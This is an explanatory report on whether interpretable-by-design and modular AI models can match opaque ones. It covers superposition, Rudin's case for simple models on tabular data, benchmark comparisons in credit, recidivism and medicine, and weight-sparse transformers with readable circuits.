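# Whether Interpretable-by-Design and Modular AI Models Can Compete Well Enough to Redirect Research

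## What is claimed, and what would count as competitive or as tipping?

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of AI research that builds models whose workings people can follow. Developers train most modern AI systems on large amounts of data, and nobody can fully explain how the resulting systems work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes language models as "grown, not built". Some researchers think people could build interpretable models that are about as useful, and that a limited period of support (grants, computing time, rules for buyers) could make such models the norm.

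That view needs three premises, and any one of them could fail while the other two hold:

1. Readable models already match opaque ones on some kinds of problem.
2. Where readable models still lag, research can close the gap.
3. Temporary support would be enough, because readable models would afterwards keep attracting researchers and money on their own.

### Networks, black boxes and two ways of explaining them

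A neural network is a long calculation that simple units, called neurons, carry out in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed after training. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it changes with the input. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to lower the training loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

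Most large language models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw directly on the tokens before it. In some earlier designs, according to *You Could Have Invented Transformers*, information had to pass through many layers to get from one end of a long text to the other, and even something as simple as a pronoun could be lost.

Anyone who runs a network can look at all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. She considers COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, a black box only because it is secret, so publishing it would solve the problem. A large neural network would still be too complicated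 to comprehend if its weights were published.

Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain an already trained model. Some methods vary the input and watch the output, while others look for concepts in the activations. Builders of interpretable-by-design models constrain them from the start so that people can understand the parts that compute the output. The two camps have disagreed about competitiveness all along. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes one camp as believing that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and the other as believing that this constraint is unnecessary and too restrictive for competitive performance.

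Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation rests partly on logic. If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model, so if they still need the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs correctly while misdescribing how the model produces them. For example, because criminal history correlates with race, an explanation that uses race may reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't.

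*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), uses a causal test to distinguish interpretable designs from those that only have an explanation attached. The interpretable components must lie on the "critical computation path", so that modifying them directly alters the output. A loan model that first estimates "stable income" and then decides from that estimate passes the test, because changing the estimate can change the decision. A separate program that detects "stable income" inside an ordinary network fails, because deleting the program leaves the network's computation unchanged.

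Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because every working neuron in an ordinary network also lies on the computation path. A person still has to understand the component, and the survey acknowledges that the field has no widely accepted way to measure that understanding. The survey also counts some hybrid designs as intrinsic even though information flows around the readable part through a side channel, so these models may perform well because of the part nobody can read.

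### Superposition

Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons are so hard to interpret. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is open", and networks seem to store features as directions in the space of their activations. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a layer of d neurons has a d-dimensional space, with room for only d such directions. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that there is room for far more if the angles only need to be close to right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard probability bound guarantees that more than 20,000 directions can fit with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular.

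*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in very small networks, including one with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network fitted in extra features by storing them in overlapping directions.

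Simple arithmetic gives the gain and the cost. Let five features share two neurons, their directions spread evenly at 72 degrees. Each feature, when present alone at full strength, produces these activations:

| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A responds to all five features, so watching it alone reveals very little. To recover a feature, the next layer measures how far the pair of activations points in that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is present, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so a threshold a little above 0.31 removes every false reading. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the method fails because the reading is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent.

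So overlap is useful when features rarely occur together. This is plausibly true of language, since most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given sentence.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. If so, a network whose features don't share neurons needs more neurons to hold the same features, and therefore more compute each time it is trained. This bears directly on whether research can close the gap, but it is still a hypothesis. They say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and a neuron that reacts to several unrelated things suggests superposition but doesn't prove it.

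### Who wants to redirect research

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) is an early call for a change of direction. In it, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub, describes the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah wanted the machine learning community to realign. Researchers mostly made progress by trying things and keeping whatever scored best on benchmarks. He wanted them to find out why their models worked and use that understanding to improve them, which the post calls deliberate design.

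The tools Olah had in mind were for reading ordinary networks after training, and the post does not propose architectures that are readable by construction. Its most radical idea is "microscope AI", where people train a model to predict, look inside to see what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive. In the comments he called the summary accurate and said he saw "a big gap in effectiveness" between principled design and the methods then in use.

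*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how a research field might change direction. Academic careers in machine learning depended on papers that set new records, so Olah helped found Distill, a journal that gave researchers credit for explaining models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits they had not built. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, liked the aim but thought the rewards for such work were still too small for the effort.

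Rudin's proposal is much closer to the claim. She wants organisations to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. For certain decisions, she suggests a ban on deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She is most confident that such models exist for data whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of prior arrests. The New Lines Institute, a think tank, has made a similar case to US policymakers for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older techniques. It is mainly concerned with the limits of machine learning and American leadership in whatever comes next.

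An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes*, comes closest to making the whole claim. Its author expects that a completely interpretable model would find buyers in medicine, banking and power grids even if it were ten times less efficient, and that regulators could then require such models because the market had shown they were possible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also worries about opacity and calls understanding AI models a task of "overriding importance". But the research he backs examines the inner workings of models that companies already build, so it doesn't require them to build models differently.

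### Three meanings of "modular"

Proposals for readable AI often recommend modular designs, and the word covers at least three different things.

A mixture of experts is a single network that contains many subnetworks and sends each token to a few of them. This is mainly what Gao, Meng and colleagues mean by modularity. They note that developers usually tune the routing to spread the load evenly, without regard to whether each expert has a subject that a person could name. The network's connections are also not sparse, because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

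People can also train parts separately, say one on medical text and another on legal text, and join them afterwards. They then set the boundary between the parts by choosing the data for each, and an owner may be able to remove one part without retraining the others. The owner may still not know how a part computes, even knowing what data it was trained on.

Other systems combine several models and tools. For example, one model drafts a plan, another searches, and an ordinary program checks the arithmetic. People may be able to read what passes between the components even when each component is a black box. Hubinger's 2019 post mentions Eric Drexler's work on "comprehensive AI services" as an exception to the general assumption that advanced AI will be agents. A good result for such a system is not evidence that anyone can interpret a mixture of experts.

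### Three standards of "competitive"

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two kinds. A training method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. The finished system has performance competitiveness if it would do the jobs people want done. For interpretable models, it helps to distinguish three standards.

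Equal accuracy on a task is the easiest standard to check, because it only requires running both models on the same data and counting their errors. Rudin's argument rests mostly on this standard, which doesn't include the cost of building the model.

A leading AI developer cares whether an interpretable model can match a standard model's capability with the same compute, since compute used for legibility can't go into capability. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* applies this kind of test to a modified transformer that is easier to analyse mathematically. At 500 million parameters (roughly, weights), the variant needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss, and the author's overall estimate runs from 15% worse to 10% better. Logan Riggs Smith, who researches these designs, considers them one of the most underrated directions in the field. Nobody can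 yet read such a model from end to end, though. The LessWrong essay on high-stakes AI acknowledges this and adds that further constraints for interpretability could make the variant less efficient, so the 4% figure describes only a promising starting point.

The third standard is whether a model is good enough for a buyer who values legibility. Such a buyer may tolerate a tenfold cost. Networks for medical imaging have about 10 to 150 million parameters, according to the same essay, and even ten times the cost of training a small network can be small. But the argument depends on a model that nobody has yet, one that its makers can cleanly debug and make strong claims about.

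Confusing these standards produces false contradictions or hides real ones. In their survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues write that some intrinsically interpretable designs remain competitive at scale, and they cite work on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to zero. But the cited paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), reports that these models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary ones of comparable capability, so they clearly fail the equal-compute standard. Later in the survey, Gao, Meng and colleagues write that most interpretable architectures have been tested only at small or moderate scale, which seems the better guide to where language models stand.

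### What tipping would mean

Tipping is a change in the direction of research that continues after the support that caused it ends. A change that lasts only as long as the funding requires a permanent subsidy, which may still be worthwhile but is a different policy with a different cost.

If a government covered the extra cost of readable models for five years, researchers might use that time to write the missing software, train students and find methods that bring the cost down to that of ordinary models. If they succeeded, the payments could stop and developers would have no reason to switch back. But if readable models still cost ten times as much as ordinary ones after five years, most developers would switch back when the payments ended. Returns that grow with use could help a technology that is nearly competitive, but they might not be enough for one that is far behind.

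Hubinger made the hopeful case in a comment under his 2019 post, arguing that even if developers take the fastest path without regard to safety, it is a win "if you can make the fastest path available to us a safer one". The new direction could then last even if nobody cared about legibility. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) imagined a trick that solves AI safety outright but adds 10% to the compute for training any model, and doubted that the field would adopt it. If he is right, even a small disadvantage that recurs with every model could undo the change in direction.

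Much therefore depends on which costs recur. Rudin says that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard toolkits offer little support for interpretable methods. A temporary programme could fix both problems, since the trained students and the software would remain after it ended. She also says that interpretable models take more expert time to build and earn their developers less, because a company can hardly license a rule short enough to fit on an index card. Her remedy is to pay the developer a lump sum to release the model to the public, but each new model would need another payment.

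A market can also sustain interpretable models without tipping research toward them. Hospitals might keep buying them for decades, at a premium and without subsidy, while the companies that train the largest language models continue as before. Research on those language models would tip only if interpretability stopped requiring extra compute, or if the developers had a lasting reason to accept the extra compute.

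## Do interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data?

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their information as tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning, such as income or age. The best evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes comes from such data. In her 2019 paper, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She writes that when the columns are meaningful and the data is well prepared, deep neural networks and other complex models often perform no better than much simpler ones.

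Part of her case is that interpretable models help people improve their data. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some more than a century old. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and building better columns than by changing algorithms. Most benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they don't measure this benefit.

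Rudin also distrusts published comparisons, because researchers tend to tune their own algorithm more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The same caution applies to comparisons by people who build interpretable models.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for the missing trade-off starts from the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one. If L(f) is the share of cases that model f gets wrong, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst picks, then f belongs to the set when

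L(f) ≤ L(best model in the class) + θ

Rudin argues that if many different models have errors within a small tolerance of the best, at least one of them is probably a model that people can understand. For example, if the best error is 20% and the tolerance is one percentage point, this set includes every model with an error of 21% or less.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that a large Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one) guarantees a simpler accurate model only under certain conditions, one of which is that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct data with a tiny Rashomon set. For example, if the outcome is "yes" exactly when an even number of twenty yes/no columns are "yes", and every combination is equally common,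 a model that ignores even one column does no better than a coin toss.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) point to noisy outcomes as a reason simple models can do well on real data. For example, nobody can perfectly predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, because that depends partly on things missing from the data, such as whether the person finds a job.

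Noise can narrow the gap between two models' error rates. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of cases and model B on 15%. If chance then flips each outcome with a probability of 20%, model A's error rises to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%, and model B's rises to 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so B now belongs to a Rashomon set with a tolerance of three points.

Semenova and colleagues trace a longer path from noise to simplicity, in four steps:

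1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. A model with error rate e has variance e(1 − e), so model A's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. In their bound on this discrepancy, the main term is √(2σ² log(|R|/δ) / n), where σ² is the variance, |R| is the number of good models, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and n is the number of rows. For model A's variance, the noise makes this term about 46% larger if nothing else changes.
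3. Analysts notice the discrepancy when they test on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger fraction of the simpler class is close to that class's best model, which makes a good and even simpler model easier to find.

When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, testing on held-out data favoured shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the fraction of models in a class that performed nearly as well as the best one fell as the class became more complex.

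The fourth step does not by itself show that simple models match black boxes, because a Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model *in its own class*. A class of very short trees could be full of "good" models that are all worse than a black box. The accuracy claim depends on the third step, where the simpler class does at least as well on held-out data. Semenova and colleagues say that experiments, more than tight theory, support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets. The bound also depends on the number of rows, n. Its main term shrinks tenfold when n grows a hundredfold, so noise should push analysts toward simple models less strongly when they have a lot of data.

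### Trees, rules, scores and curves

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes/no conditions until each case reaches a prediction. A rule list does the same in a single column of "if" and "else if" statements. Older algorithms choose the conditions one at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment, and Rudin says that they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer ones search for the model that minimises

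share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in principle because the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS, an algorithm for rule lists, can provably skip most of them, and it found the best list for one Florida criminal-justice dataset in under a minute.

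A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts about a case and adds them up. Doctors have long made such systems by hand. RiskSLIM, another algorithm from this line of research, chooses the facts and their points together, limiting the points for each fact to between −10 and 10.

Generalized additive models are more flexible. They replace the fixed points with a curve for each column:

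log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, b is a base score, and each function f turns the value of one column into points. The curve for age can fall steeply and then level off, which a straight line cannot do.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model. The algorithm fits a very small tree to one column, adds a fraction of its output to the prediction, and moves to the next column to correct some of the remaining error. After many rounds, it sums each column's trees into a single curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such trees generally beat other ways of fitting additive models. EBMs can also include terms for pairs of columns, which people can inspect as heat maps.

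Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, publish the points that their additive model gives for one column, a summary score called External Risk Estimate:

| External Risk Estimate | Points toward default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

A small model with this column, two others and a base score of −0.300 shows how points become a prediction. An applicant's External Risk Estimate of 60 contributes 1.799, and the other two columns contribute −0.600 and 0.200. Everything except the 1.799 is invented here. The total is −0.300 + 1.799 − 0.600 + 0.200 = 1.099, and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^−1.099), or 75%. If the estimate were 73 and nothing else changed, the total would be −0.431 and the probability 39%, so the applicant can see exactly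 how much that column mattered.

### Recidivism, credit and pneumonia

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS, the commercial score that the courts use, takes more than 130 factors.

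Interpretable models are about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy on ten test sets and COMPAS, a secret risk score, averaged 66.0%, with standard deviations of nearly two points. Both produced more false positives for Black defendants than for white ones, so an interpretable model can have the same disparity as a black box, though people can at least see its rules.

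This well-known result is limited evidence against black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys rather than with a standard machine learning algorithm, so beating it is little evidence that a model can match boosted trees or neural networks. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable algorithms predict recidivism about equally well. Both models are wrong about a third of the time, which also fits her account of noisy outcomes.

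The credit case is a better test because it includes serious machine learning baselines. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 home-loan records with 23 columns and challenged researchers to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a special award. Their model groups the columns into ten themes, such as delinquency, estimates the risk of default from each, and combines the estimates.

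Chen and colleagues report that the model predicted 73.8% of cases correctly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 0.806. XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, reached 73.2% and 0.800, and the best neural network reached 73.1% and 0.800. These differences are small compared with the variation between test sets, which was about two points.

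Data preparation mattered more than the choice of model. The black-box figures above are for models that used the entry's binned columns, which replace numbers with ranges like those in the table above. With the original columns, XGBoost got 70.9% and the same neural network got 68.4%. Binning raised plain logistic regression from 69.9% to 73.1%, level with the black boxes. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original competition entry, gives the likely reason, which is that each of the 23 columns was already interpretable and most algorithms perform about equally on such data.

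Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls an earlier example from credit scoring. In 2001, Bruce Hoadley of FICO (then Fair Isaac) reported that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights, and that his models performed the same with anywhere from 27 to 36 columns. The statistician Leo Breiman, who thought accuracy usually required complexity, dismissed the case as an exception.

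In the most famous medical case, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Because the model was additive, doctors could find the asthma term and correct it.

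A black box trained on the same records could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. Testing on held-out records from the same hospitals would not catch this, because asthma really did predict survival there. Correcting the asthma term would probably make the model slightly less accurate on those records but much safer. So in at least some medical settings, equal accuracy on old records understates the value of a readable model.

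### What broader comparisons find

Three well-chosen cases can't establish a general rule. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, trained 68,500 models to compare seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This means that interpretable models don't always perform worse, though black boxes could still have performed better on some of the twenty datasets.

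*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, but it compares only interpretable models, so it doesn't show whether they match black boxes. It tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting categories on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting categories. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which supports Rudin's warning that readable models take more effort to build.

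Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) show more clearly where the losses occur. In *XNNTAB*, they compared simple models and their own design, XNNTab, with XGBoost on seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every category equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
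| Adult (income) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Churn (lost customers) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Covertype (forest type) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gesture (hand movement) | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Car (car ratings) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

The best simple model is within three points of XGBoost on income and credit, but almost ten points behind on forest type and 19 behind on gestures. This roughly fits the noise explanation. Other black boxes classify forest type with about 97% accuracy, so the outcome contains little noise and a complicated model can be much more accurate than a simple one. Semenova and colleagues likewise found fewer near-best trees for the car data than for the COMPAS and FICO data.

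The gesture data fits less neatly, since even XGBoost does badly on it. The problem may be the columns, which record the motion of body parts from moment to moment, because one such measurement means little by itself.

XNNTab closes most of these gaps, but it is questionable whether it is interpretable by design. It trains an ordinary neural network, uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of features, and predicts from those features. A separate program then looks for a rule to describe each feature. These rules are post-hoc labels and often incomplete. On the income data, one rule covers only 38% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They did not test an EBM, which might have done much better than logistic regression.

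### Tabular foundation models

For years the strongest black boxes on tabular data were programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, found that neural networks had matched or passed them. Its first version tested 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from more than 1,000. EBMs ranked above random forests, an older kind of black box, but below XGBoost, CatBoost and a similar program called LightGBM.

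Some of the new leaders are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL. Developers pretrain these large transformers on many tables. An analyst then gives the model the rows with known outcomes and the row to predict, and it makes the prediction without further training. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (mindfulmodeler, 2026) describes a 2026 ranking in which a version of TabPFN was the best single model on TabArena, and only an expensive combination of many models scored higher. The newsletter adds that researchers from TabPFN's lab help run the benchmark, but says there is no sign of foul play.

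A model's leaderboard position doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing an interpretable model. *Position* (2026), a paper on evidence for state-of-the-art claims, explains that TabArena combines results with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. A model that wins narrowly on nearly every dataset can therefore gain a large lead.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) report plain accuracy on four collections of datasets, which makes it easier to judge how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. TICL³ is their own interpretable design.

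| Collection (datasets) | EBM | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The EBM matches CatBoost on two collections and trails it by one or two points on the others. Rudin's claim would look about right if CatBoost were still the best black box available. But the EBM trails the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, which on TALENT means about 30% more errors. When predicting numbers, the EBM's typical error is also about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

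Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training data at 1,600 rows per dataset, so they didn't test what happens with much more data. AIMultiple, an analyst firm, tested newer foundation models on 19 datasets and found that these models also led on the large ones. On large tables of numbers, three of the foundation models averaged an AUC of 99.6%, against 97.0% for XGBoost. Logistic regression stayed fairly close on small tables of numbers, at 91.2% against 93.7% for the leader, but fell to 77.5% on small tables that mixed numbers with categories. AIMultiple's result is a reason to doubt that the foundation models' lead disappears with more rows, but 19 datasets is a small sample.

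In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not. The new averages don't test that claim directly because they mix noisy and nearly noise-free datasets. The foundation models' lead could come entirely from nearly noise-free datasets like Covertype. A fair test would sort the datasets by noise and check whether the lead disappears on the noisiest ones. But Rudin's Rashomon argument is about what can be learned from one dataset about its best model, and it leaves out that foundation models have learned from many other tables, which may give them better starting guesses.

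The answer also matters for policy, because a reliable lead of even one point could exempt a foundation model from Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes.

Researchers are already trying to build interpretable versions of tabular foundation models. TICL³ first fits one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar rows and fits a small linear correction to them. It adds the two sets of coefficients to get a single linear rule that makes the prediction. The method trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beats CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

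The drawback is that people can read the final rule but not how it was derived. The foundation model chooses the similar rows and supplies the predictions that the rule imitates. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a column with a coefficient of zero may still affect the result by changing which rows count as similar. A bank could tell an applicant how its rule weighed her income, but not why it used that rule for her and a different one for her neighbour. Another recent design, ShapPFN, adds up a contribution from each column, but a transformer computes every contribution.

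### Can people read the accurate ones?

Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The three-rule recidivism model easily does, but the interpretable models that come closest to black boxes on broad benchmarks are usually much larger.

An additive model of a table with 20 columns has 20 curves, and if it also includes every pair of columns, it gains 190 heat maps, for a total of 210 terms. Billa and colleagues distinguish two senses of "interpretable" and classify the EBM as *decomposable*, meaning that people can understand each part separately. The other sense is *simulatable*, meaning that people can work through the whole model themselves, as they can with a short decision tree. A 210-term model is not simulatable, given the psychological finding, cited by Rudin, that people can hold about seven things in mind at once.

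Decomposability is still very useful. A doctor who suspects a problem with asthma can go straight to the asthma curve, however many other curves there are. Decomposability is less useful for finding a problem that nobody suspects, or for seeing how 200 small contributions combine. XNNTab's explanations have the same problem. On the forest data, an average decision uses 115 active features, whose rules have about two conditions each, so a full explanation could contain about 250 conditions.

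Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that additive models with very few columns can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. An error that affects 1% of patients barely changes average accuracy, so the score can hide this unfairness. The researchers also found that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another. Here the Rashomon effect is a drawback, because two hospitals could train equally accurate models and draw opposite conclusions about the same risk factor. Each model's curve for that factor would correctly describe the model but might be misleading about the disease.

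### Where the result holds

Interpretable models match black boxes most reliably when the columns are meaningful, the outcome is noisy, the columns mostly act separately or in pairs, and a skilled analyst has time to prepare the data. Much of the data in lending, criminal justice and medicine fits this description, and an EBM trained on it will often be within a point or two of the best older black boxes. Tabular foundation models may have widened the gap again, though it is still unclear by how much on noisy data. For a lender, a gap of 1.5 points would mean about 150 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Whether that is too many depends on what errors the lender can catch by reading the model and whether the law requires an explanation.

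Raw images don't meet most of these conditions. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, because it might show part of a chair in one photograph and sky in the next. Meaning comes from how thousands of pixels fit together, so a separate curve for each one would be useless. The outcome also contains little noise, because the same picture always has the same correct label. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for individual pixels and looks for other kinds of interpretability. One network she describes identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. People can read those final comparisons, but an ordinary deep network still computes the features being compared.

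Text also lacks columns with fixed meanings, since the seventeenth word of one document has no particular relation to the seventeenth word of another. Rudin counts language among the problems with little noise, which seems right for deciding whether an email is spam but less so for predicting the next word, since many sentences could continue in several ways. Even there, noise gives simple models little help, because its effect shrinks as the number of examples grows, and developers train language models on trillions of tokens. The data doesn't supply features that people can understand, so an interpretable language model has to learn them.

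## Can a language model be made readable by making it sparse?

Ordinary training doesn't require a language model to keep its features separate, and the model seems to store many of them in overlapping directions. Sparse training is meant to prevent this overlap while the model is learning. Weight sparsity removes connections, so each neuron takes input from only a few others. Activation sparsity can keep every connection but allows only a few neurons to be active for each token.

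### Training with most weights at zero

The main work on weight sparsity is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. Their procedure adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. Start with a dense network and update all of its weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
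3. Tighten the limit gradually. Over roughly the first half of training, the share of weights that may be nonzero falls steadily from 100% to its target, which is about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
4. Train for the remaining time at the target.

The gradual start matters because nobody knows in advance which connections the model will need. A connection set to zero after one update can return after a later one, because the researchers still compute an update for every weight, including the zeros. They also limit activations mildly, letting about one in four be nonzero.

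One part of the model stays dense, a table that records how likely each token is to follow any given token. People can read this table easily, and because of it the sparse part does not need to store common pairs.

Because the limit is on the number of nonzero weights, the researchers can make a model much wider without giving it more connections. A wider model has more neurons to represent its features, so the features need to share neurons less often.

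### Finding the part that does a task

A sparse model still has far too many connections to read in one sitting. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

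For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node (a neuron, or one of the channels through which layers pass information) an on/off switch, and trained the switches to minimise

error on the task + penalty × number of nodes left on

A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training data, rather than going to zero, so it carries no information about the current input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

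The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

At a fixed width, a sparser model had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. That is encouraging for research aimed at closing the gap with dense models, but the extra width also adds to the training compute, which was already 100 to 1,000 times that of a comparable dense model.

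### Closing a string

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is called a channel. Some layers contain ordinary neurons, which process one token at a time, and others contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each earlier one, then copies a "value" mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

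The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges (nonzero weights), and it works in two steps:

1. In the earliest layer of neurons, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head looks back to wherever the quotation mark was and copies its type.

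The model then predicts the matching mark. A programmer might have written much the same procedure by hand.

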